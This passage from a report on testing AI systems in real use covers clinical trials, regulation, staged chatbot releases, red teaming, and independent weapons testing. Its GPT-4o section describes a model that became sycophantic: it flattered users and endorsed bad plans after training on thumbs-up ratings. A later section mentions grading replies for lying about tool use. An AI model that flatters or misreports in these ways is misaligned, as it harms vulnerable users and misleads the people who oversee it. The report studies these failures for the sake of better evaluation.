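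The evidence from patients was much weaker. In calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial that followed

A trial at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 tested the effect on patients more directly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

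Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). However, the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not demonstrate a benefit, and its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

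The notes did improve again. Reviewers examined 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. The result for treatment plans was similar.

Several factors may explain why better notes did not measurably improve health. Treatment rarely failed even without the tool, which left little room for improvement. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The number would be higher still because patients of the same clinician are not independent. The researchers estimated from simulations that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take over 100,000 patients.

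Clinicians also made limited use of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and disregarded it in 23%. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial included no extra incentives to use the tool. The effect might have been larger with coaching, but the trial gives a better idea of what would happen at a clinic that installed the tool without coaching or incentives.

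Finally, the earlier rollout ended only four days before the trial began. Any clinicians in the control group who had used AI Consult during the rollout may have kept the habits they learned, which would have made the two groups more alike.

The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. A clinic could reasonably use the tool because it improves records and costs little, but this evidence does not justify promising patients a faster recovery.

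### More cancers found in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden was much larger and tested a narrower use of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, software estimated the risk from each mammogram, used that estimate to assign it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

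Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier analyses of the trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. Combining these rates with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives approximate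 numbers of cancers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

A difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. A simple 95% interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was not higher by more than a preset margin, and it succeeded.

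Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have contained about the same number with cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, since screening with AI found 76 more and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Early detection may greatly benefit a woman whose tumour would have become dangerous. It can also lead to overdiagnosis, in which doctors find a tumour that would never have caused symptoms and the woman may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The trial can't yet show how many women had each kind of tumour.

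One encouraging result, reported by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, is that invasive interval cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, were 16% less common with AI. But the numbers are again small.

MASAI is therefore strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers with much less work, but it does not show that fewer women die of breast cancer. Finding that out would take many more years of follow-up. The result is also specific to version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software and to a workflow in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

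### Monitoring a system that changes its own results

Once staff act on a model's alerts, the harm they prevent can make the model look inaccurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and a model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent trial, where staff don't see the alerts, its sensitivity would be 80% and half of its alerts would be correct. If staff see the alerts and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations, only 40 patients deteriorate, 20 of whom the model flagged. Its sensitivity appears to have fallen to 50%, and only one alert in eight looks correct. A hospital with a simple rule for switching off inaccurate models might therefore lose one that was helping staff prevent 60 deteriorations.

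Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, warn about this effect and recommend measuring the results of the whole workflow, preferably in a randomised trial. If that isn't possible, a hospital can introduce the system one ward at a time and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. It can also compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If staff receive alerts for risk scores of 60 or more, patients who score 59 and 60 should be nearly alike apart from the alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to it. This comparison provides little information about patients with much higher scores, for whom the alert may matter most.

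When a doctor hardly edits a letter drafted by a generative system, the draft may have been good or the doctor may have barely read it. Human corrections can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the disagreements. Somebody therefore has to examine a sample of disagreements, and preferably some agreements as well.

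Researchers have published little about how hospitals do this in practice. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies on testing and monitoring after development, only some of which covered systems in live use. Most of the live evidence came from rich countries and from radiology. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review in which 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. Plans should at least state in advance when to stop. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when the data it needs are missing or its performance goes outside set limits.

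### Rules in the United States and Britain

A regulator approves a particular version of a product, but developers may want to change an AI system every few months. Since 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Guidance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in December 2024 divides the plan for an AI device into a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

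For the kidney model, a plan might allow retraining on images from new ultrasound machines if sensitivity stayed above 95%, but not extending the model to adults. This is a reasonable compromise, though its value depends on the tests in the plan. If those tests used only stored images, a new version could reach clinics with a problem like the one with the file format.

The FDA's approach to evidence from use was less settled at that time. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance after sale, and in September it asked the public how best to measure that performance in real use. US law exempts from FDA review certain software that advises clinicians and lets them check the reasons for the advice. This exemption might cover an assistant like AI Consult, but it does not cover software that analyses mammograms.

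Systems that act without a clinician are harder to fit into these rules. In June 2026, ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, chose teams for a three-year programme to build an autonomous AI agent for patients with heart disease. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the programme is also meant to make the FDA define a lasting route to authorisation for such agents. Even a silent trial can raise a legal question. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that US ethics boards must decide whether the system under test counts as a medical device.

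In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require makers of medical devices, including AI software, to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing evidence from their devices' use. Makers must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15 days; previously they had up to 30. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator published non-binding principles for change control plans, which cover changes to approved systems. The MHRA also works with makers, through a scheme called AI Airlock, on how to test and monitor particular AI products.

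Before an NHS organisation in England uses new health software, it must prepare its own clinical safety case, a documented argument that the software is safe enough for its intended use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial whose results helped staff choose the system's settings and write the safety case. Local evidence like this usefully supplements incident reports, which depend on someone noticing that the system was wrong.

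## How AI companies and public testers bring in real users

A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of tasks and no single workplace where its makers could try it first, so AI companies can't closely follow the clinical sequence of silent trials and supervised use. They bring in real users mainly by releasing a model in stages and by testing new models on conversations that people had with older ones. Government agencies and independent researchers usually can't do either, so they have to recruit users themselves.

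### Staged release

Companies merge or skip some steps of a staged release for small updates, but a full sequence looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who uses the model | What the company measures | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Test scores, faults, specialists' impressions | A failed safety test, or doubts that nobody can explain away |
| Trusted testers | Invited outsiders, including people who attack the safeguards | Ways round the safeguards, usefulness in particular fields | Serious harm that the safeguards don't prevent |
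| Small share of traffic | A random sample of ordinary users | Ratings, patterns of use, failures compared with the old model | More failures than with the old model |
| General release | Everyone | The same, plus complaints and rare failures | A problem too serious to fix while people use the model |
| Monitoring | Everyone | Changes over weeks and months | Results outside limits set in advance, which should lead to withdrawal |

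OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then reviewed ChatGPT updates. OpenAI first ran a new model on stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. Its own specialists also spent much time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered direct harm that a malicious user could do, but also covered the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, staff and outsiders attacked the safeguards. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions of a product, with a small number of users. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they used the model.

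A failed safety test could stop a release, but OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress, and it treated the specialists' impressions only as advice. The company made the final decision, and neither outside testers nor users could overrule it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a US order now asks AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. Officials can then object, but the request doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

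The length of each step matters as much as its size. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and gives a new model 1% of them. Serious failures occur in 3 of every 10,000 conversations with the new model and 1 in 10,000 with the old one. If the company notices every failure, after one day it would expect three with the new model and one in a comparison group of the same size, which is almost no evidence that the new model is worse. After five days it would expect 15 and five, a gap that chance alone would produce only about one time in 25.

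A company can withdraw a new model only if it has kept the old one ready to run. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't withdraw it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Such a company has a stronger reason to test with users before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or had mental health problems.

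Before release, the model generally did well on the stored tests, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the specialists said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the specialists' vague unease and released the model.

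OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, engineers quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so very many people could have used the faulty model in those five days.

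The rollout took about a day, and the problem took about three days to become clear. A slower rollout would probably have exposed fewer people, but it would also have produced fewer complaints, so the company might have taken longer to notice the problem.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. These are the company's own early conclusions, and no outsider has had the data to check them.

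### Why a larger user trial would have given the same answer

According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement about the case, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An example with invented figures shows that a larger A/B test would not have solved this.

In 5% of conversations, a user describes a bad plan, such as quitting a job to live on lottery winnings. The old model endorses 20% of these plans and the new model endorses 60%. Users approve of 90% of the answers that endorse their plan and 40% of those that object. Among these users, approval of the old model is

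0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 50%,

and approval of the new one is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70%.

If 72% of all other users approve of each model, overall approval rises from 70.9% for the old model to 71.9% for the new one. The increase happens because the new model does three times as much harm.

With 1,000 conversations in each group, the 95% interval for that one-point rise runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better, so a cautious company might hold the update back. With 100,000 in each group, it runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points better, and the company can be nearly certain that users prefer the new model. Users do prefer it, but the company needed to know whether it was good for them. A developer test would have answered that with far fewer conversations: if staff typed in 200 bad plans, the old model would endorse about 40 and the new one about 120.

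The real A/B test had a further weakness, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it. This is similar to letting developers train on the test set. A model trained to get high ratings was likely to get them in the test, whether or not its answers had improved.

Other measures would have worked better, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later, or whether an independent reader thought the model should have objected. Both are slower and more expensive to collect than a click, and the first would delay every update by a month. A company could reasonably reserve such measures for larger changes, but that rule would probably have excluded this update, which OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle.

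### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a specialist's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try the model early and comment on it.

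The promise to let judgement block a release is probably the most important of these, because only the specialists had noticed anything wrong beforehand. But specialists who often feel that a model is slightly off will sometimes hold up a good one, and OpenAI has not said how often such doubts are justified. A sycophancy test is a more reliable safeguard against this fault, but it would not catch the next fault that nobody has thought to measure.

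The alpha phase may help less than it seems to. People who volunteer to try unfinished software are not typical users. If OpenAI mainly asks them whether they like the model, they could make the same mistake as the people in the A/B test. They would be more useful if OpenAI asked them to report specific answers that worried them.

### Tests built from real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes a four-step method for testing a new model on real users' messages before its release.

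The company first draws a representative sample of recent conversations, so that ordinary requests appear about as often as in real use. Most safety tests contain a much higher share of difficult or malicious requests than a chatbot normally receives, which makes them good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often faults will occur.

Next, software removes personal information. OpenAI deleted account identifiers and other identifying details, and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

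To replay a conversation, the tester keeps the start of it, which may include several exchanges, up to and including one of the user's messages. The tester then discards the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Because a real person wrote the messages, they give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Finally, a grader checks each new reply for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds, including lying about tool use and producing forbidden sexual content, and also looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. The share of replies showing a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Because there are so many replies, the grader normally has to be another language model, so people should check a random sample of its grades.

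The method needs many conversations because serious faults are usually rare. If a fault rises from 20 cases in 100,000 replies to 30, the increase could easily be chance, but a rise from 200 to 300 in a million is almost certainly not. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from successive models between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4.

Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. A comparison method that used deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This makes sense because a model can get better at resisting attacks while getting worse at everyday requests.

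The 92% figure covers only the direction of large changes, not how close the predicted rates were or how the method did with smaller changes. It may also rest on few comparisons, since OpenAI tracked only 20 kinds of fault. But it is fairly good evidence that ordinary conversations predict a model's ordinary faults better than hard test questions do.

Replays would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem if one of the graders had looked for flattery, because a large sample of conversations would have included many people who wanted encouragement. Without such a grader, the replays would have produced flattering replies without flagging them.

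### What a replay can't show

Replaying a recorded conversation with a new model shows what the model would have said, but not how the user would have answered. Suppose a woman tells the old model that she wants to stop taking her medicine. It asks why, and she mentions side effects. In the replay, the new model praises her for listening to her body instead of asking why. Her next recorded message answers a question the new model never asked, so the tester has to stop there, without knowing whether she would have argued, asked for more information or thrown the medicine away.

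The tester can start again from a later point in the same conversation, but the new model then continues from several of the old model's replies instead of its own. If the new model tends to become more flattering as a conversation goes on, replays may miss this, because no conversation in the sample contains ten of its own replies in a row.

Replaying last month's conversations also tests the new model only on requests that people made of the old one. When a new model can do more, people bring it different work, and some who had given up on chatbots come back.

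Developers could have a simulated user continue the conversation, but simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people. Replays are therefore best for checking many single replies before release, and a small trial with real users is still needed to find out what people do next. Developers could use the replays to decide what to watch for in that trial. For example, if the model praises risky health decisions more often in the replays, developers can follow up trial conversations about such decisions first.

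### Who can use the conversations

Outside testers rarely have access to users' conversations with a company's chatbot, for good privacy reasons. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Removing names may not be enough, since someone who mentions her rare disease and her job as the only vet on a small island can be identified without her name. OpenAI released only aggregate results from its study, not the conversations.

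Privacy rules also affect the company's own forecasts. People who refuse to let a company use their data may well discuss more sensitive subjects than those who agree. If so, a replay test would underestimate faults that mostly affect such conversations, and adding conversations from people who agreed would not correct this.

One alternative for outsiders is WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI tested whether replaying WildChat conversations could replace replaying private ones. For the company's own models, the rates of unwanted behaviour on WildChat were "surprisingly predictive" of the rates in actual use. OpenAI estimated the latter from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. By the rule of three, a fault that occurs in about 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replayed replies.

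This is encouraging, because an outside group can run such a test on any model it can query. But the test would have several weaknesses. People who know that strangers will read their conversations probably avoid some subjects. WildChat's conversations get older every year and include few of the long tasks people now give to agents. Developers may also have trained their models on these conversations, since they are public. Only OpenAI could compare the results with its private data, so it isn't known whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

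As a compromise, outsiders could write the grading rules, and the company could run them on its private conversations and return only the counts. The outsiders would learn much more than they do now without reading anyone's messages, but they would have to trust the company to draw a fair sample. As a partial check, they could run the same rules on WildChat and ask the company to explain any large difference.

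### The ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST recruited people for its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application in three ways. In model testing, a script sends a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, or attack testing, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal good and bad effects that nobody knew about in advance.

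*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The three tasks were planning a meal around somebody's diet, planning a trip, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. NIST chose harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. For instance, plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.

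*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States, expert or not, could join the online attack exercise in September and October 2024, and that 457 people enrolled. It argues that a company's own attack testers tend to look for harms the company has already listed, and are often too similar to one another. A related exercise in Singapore covered nine countries and languages, and its results supplied material for new benchmarks. Turning results into benchmarks is a useful way to join the two kinds of testing, because developers can't reassemble people from nine countries after every update but can repeat a benchmark.

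Field testers first talked to an application about any subject they liked. They then did the three tasks, stopping whenever they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Trained annotators separately judged the conversations. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose. They used questionnaires from 51 attackers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. NIST (2025) gives these results for three of the applications:

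| Application | Model testing | Attack testing | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each used a different model for a different task. Within each application, though, the results differed by test method. Scripted prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than field testing with people did, and made the meal planner look much riskier.

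Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators saw, the model may cope badly with automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. Annotators also judged the field sessions, and on whether the application basically worked, they gave it a risk score of 9.00 with the scripted prompts and 1.88 with the field testers. Inattentive users therefore can't explain most of the gap. The script is a plausible cause, because it consisted of eight requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, including one for a version "the more raw, the better".

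In the television task, users seem to have missed some problems. The field testers' answers produced the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, for revealing spoilers, while the annotators' score for broken rules in the field sessions was 3.26. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. Part of the difference may also be due to the annotators counting cases where the guide withheld information it was allowed to give. The annotators often found the rules hard to apply. Across the whole pilot, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules.

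These numbers are rough, because the scores have no uncertainty intervals and 19 field testers are too few to represent the public. An application's overall score is also its worst result from the three kinds of testing, so the meal planner's 6.30 came entirely from eight scripted requests. The field tests ended before any real outcome. Testers said in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody had to do so. The pilot is good evidence that one organisation can run all three kinds of test on the same application and that their results can disagree, but weak evidence about the applications themselves.

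ARIA is a research programme and does not certify products. Since the pilot, NIST has mostly worked on helping others run such tests. It lists a planning manual, dated September 2026, for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, and the public could comment on it until October 6.

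NIST also started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models on exclusive data. This sounds much closer to an independent test set than to field testing, so it would complement ARIA, not replace it.

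### FRAME and CIRCLE

Two newer proposals would collect more evidence from actual use than the ARIA pilot did. They come from overlapping groups of researchers, some of whom helped design ARIA. Schwartz and Waters propose FRAME, a shared facility with remote panels of users. CIRCLE, presented at a 2026 conference (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), is a procedure that an organisation would follow to evaluate a system in its own setting.

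| | FRAME | CIRCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question from a paying sponsor | The concerns of people where the system will be used |
| Participants | Thousands of panel members, or specialists such as nurses | Varied groups from the setting, including people who don't use AI |
| Data | Logs of each session, and participants' accounts of what they did | Conversations, participants' accounts, later actions and long-term outcomes |
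| Automated comparison | A scripted chatbot doing the same tasks | Automated tests of the same scenarios |
| Results so far | None reported | None reported, only an invented example |

FRAME would record whether people used the AI system's answer, overruled it or went back to their old way of working. People and a language model would both grade the panel's sessions and the scripted ones, so that sponsors could see where automated testing gives misleading results. The facility would publish six groups of measures: use, work patterns, access for different groups, signs of harm, value to organisations, and effects on society. Schwartz and Waters have not yet settled the formulas for these measures.

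CIRCLE's example is a school that is considering a chatbot. Teachers and parents first say what worries them, such as teachers relying on the chatbot too much. The evaluators turn this worry into something they can count, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz written by the chatbot before giving it to a class. They then run a trial with teachers from different schools, compare the results with automated tests, and explain the findings to the school in plain language. Afterwards, the school keeps monitoring how the chatbot is used and what pupils learn.

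The two proposals deal with privacy differently. FRAME would recreate an organisation's work as a set of realistic tasks for a panel, without using the organisation's internal data. This protects confidential records and makes it easier to compare systems. But like other laboratory imitations, it would leave out conditions that nobody thought to describe. CIRCLE can find such conditions because it studies the real setting, but evaluators then need consent, ethical review and limits on what they record about pupils and staff. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many organisations could not manage it alone.

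FRAME seems more practical for a company choosing between two general-purpose assistants, while a school or hospital with an unusual way of working would learn more from CIRCLE. But neither has yet been shown to predict what happens after a system goes into use. A fair first trial would use a FRAME panel and an ordinary benchmark test to make separate forecasts of how often a company's staff will reject a new assistant's answers, then compare both with the actual rate over the following three months.

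## Who runs the tests, who bears the risk and how long they take

In several of the studies described, the company that made a system also paid for its test or took part in it. OpenAI helped analyse the Kenyan rollout of an assistant built on its own model, and Google employees worked on the studies of Google's eye-screening system. The results may well be right, but readers have to rely on people who stood to gain from favourable ones. The US Congress faced this problem with weapons in the early 1980s and created a separate office to judge operational tests.

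### The case for separate testers

Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes Senator William Roth, who said at a hearing in June 1983 that contractors want to reach production as fast as possible and that the officers and civilians running a programme have their reputations at stake. He saw benefits in speed, provided that someone independent checked what the weapon could do. On the same day GAO testified, in *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of their actual performance.

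The best-known failure was the M16 rifle. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, troops in Vietnam received it despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. Congress created DOT&E in the same year that the Senate backed an independent test office by 91 votes to 5, a vote described in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In the speech *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995), one of the senators who wrote the law, compared the earlier arrangement to "students grading their own exams".

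DOT&E reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and the services need its approval for their operational test plans. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the President can remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Congress later provided that the director may advise on developer testing but may not be responsible for it, according to Conahan (1989) in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*.

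Testers can lose their independence without anybody being dishonest. If developers see the test cases, they may design for those cases, which is why the Pentagon's AI manual calls for keeping an independent test set hidden from them. Working closely with a team can also make it harder to criticise the team's product. In GAO's 1997 review of DOT&E, one of the office's officers described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach consensus. A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had recommended that DOT&E serve on such teams as a nonvoting member.

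GAO examined 13 weapons for that review. In five cases DOT&E reached a different conclusion from the service that ran the test, usually a less favourable one. Army testers, for example, judged the M1A2 tank suitable for use, but DOT&E judged it unreliable and unsafe because the turret moved without a command, the machine gun sometimes fired by accident and hot surfaces burned the crew. DOT&E insisted on further testing, which the Army thought unnecessary. The faults appeared again, engineers changed the design, and a later test showed that the safety problems were fixed.

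This is good evidence that a separate office makes tests more thorough, but weaker evidence that it makes weapons better, since GAO had no comparable programmes without DOT&E and did not measure results in combat. An independent office also needs enough staff to do its job. In 1988, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that tests under DOT&E's oversight still tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. Conahan added that the office watched few tests in person and relied mainly on the services' own reports. DOT&E also can't stop a programme. The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 despite the unfavourable report, and did the same for a surveillance aircraft called Joint STARS, which had met only 18 of its 71 performance criteria.

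### Sharing the data but not the verdict

Supporters of integrated testing reply that only the verdict has to be independent and the two groups can safely share the data. Complete separation also has drawbacks. In 1986, a presidential commission complained that developer and operational testing were "too divorced" and that operational testing came too late.

Some of the cases in GAO's 1997 review support this reply. The Air Force concluded from one set of tests that a cluster weapon was effective and suitable, while DOT&E concluded from the same tests only that it might be. After more testing, DOT&E accepted the weapon for low-altitude attacks. In another case, DOT&E reanalysed the Army's data on the Longbow Apache helicopter and found that crews had used an unplanned firing technique, which the Army's report had not mentioned, in more than half of their engagements.

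Sharing data works less well when evaluators can't see how it was produced. In the Joint STARS tests, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report" when hills blocked the radar's view. DOT&E objected because readers would think the radar had searched the area and found it empty. For an upgrade to another radar aircraft, DOT&E insisted that military staff learn to operate the contractor's data-extraction equipment, so that the contractor no longer handled the results.

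DOT&E could insist on this because the services needed its approval. Outside evaluators of a commercial AI model usually work by invitation, and the company decides which version they test, for how long and with what records. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back, even if the company has never made a threat. The Pentagon's test agencies had a similar worry in the 1980s, when they had to use data from contractors and developers to predict how weapons would perform.

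The reply therefore holds if evaluators have a right to the raw records, can add their own tests and can publish without the developer's permission. Otherwise, they give an independent opinion on evidence the developer selected.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, beyond those required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

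According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. A GAO table published in June 2026 lists only 89 posts before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some of the lost posts. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Other published counts differ, but all show a cut of more than a third. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

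GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the fields where expertise ran short. Ending the contract also cut off access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database, so an evaluator can evidently lose access to data even when no developer withholds it.

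By February 2026 the oversight list also covered only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" rapid-fielding programmes, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, which cites GAO's briefing. DOT&E's staff worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid operational tests.

Staff who have lost colleagues have a reason to describe the damage as serious, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, though such a fault might take years to appear. The loss of data access and the fall in the number of programmes are documented. The department has also not shown Congress the analysis behind the expected savings, according to the same letter. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the department denied that the cuts were related to the office's interest in the Golden Dome missile defence project and repeated that they removed redundancies.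 Officials who spoke to CNN disagreed that the cuts removed redundancies, because no other office independently audits equipment for all the services.

Programme managers have complained for decades that independent testing takes too much time and money. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns against waste, argued in *Congressional watchdog confirms weapon testing benefits* (2015) that a GAO report from that year had disproved the complaint. POGO is hardly neutral, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who say the testing office was a major cause of delay.

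### The dispute over public reports

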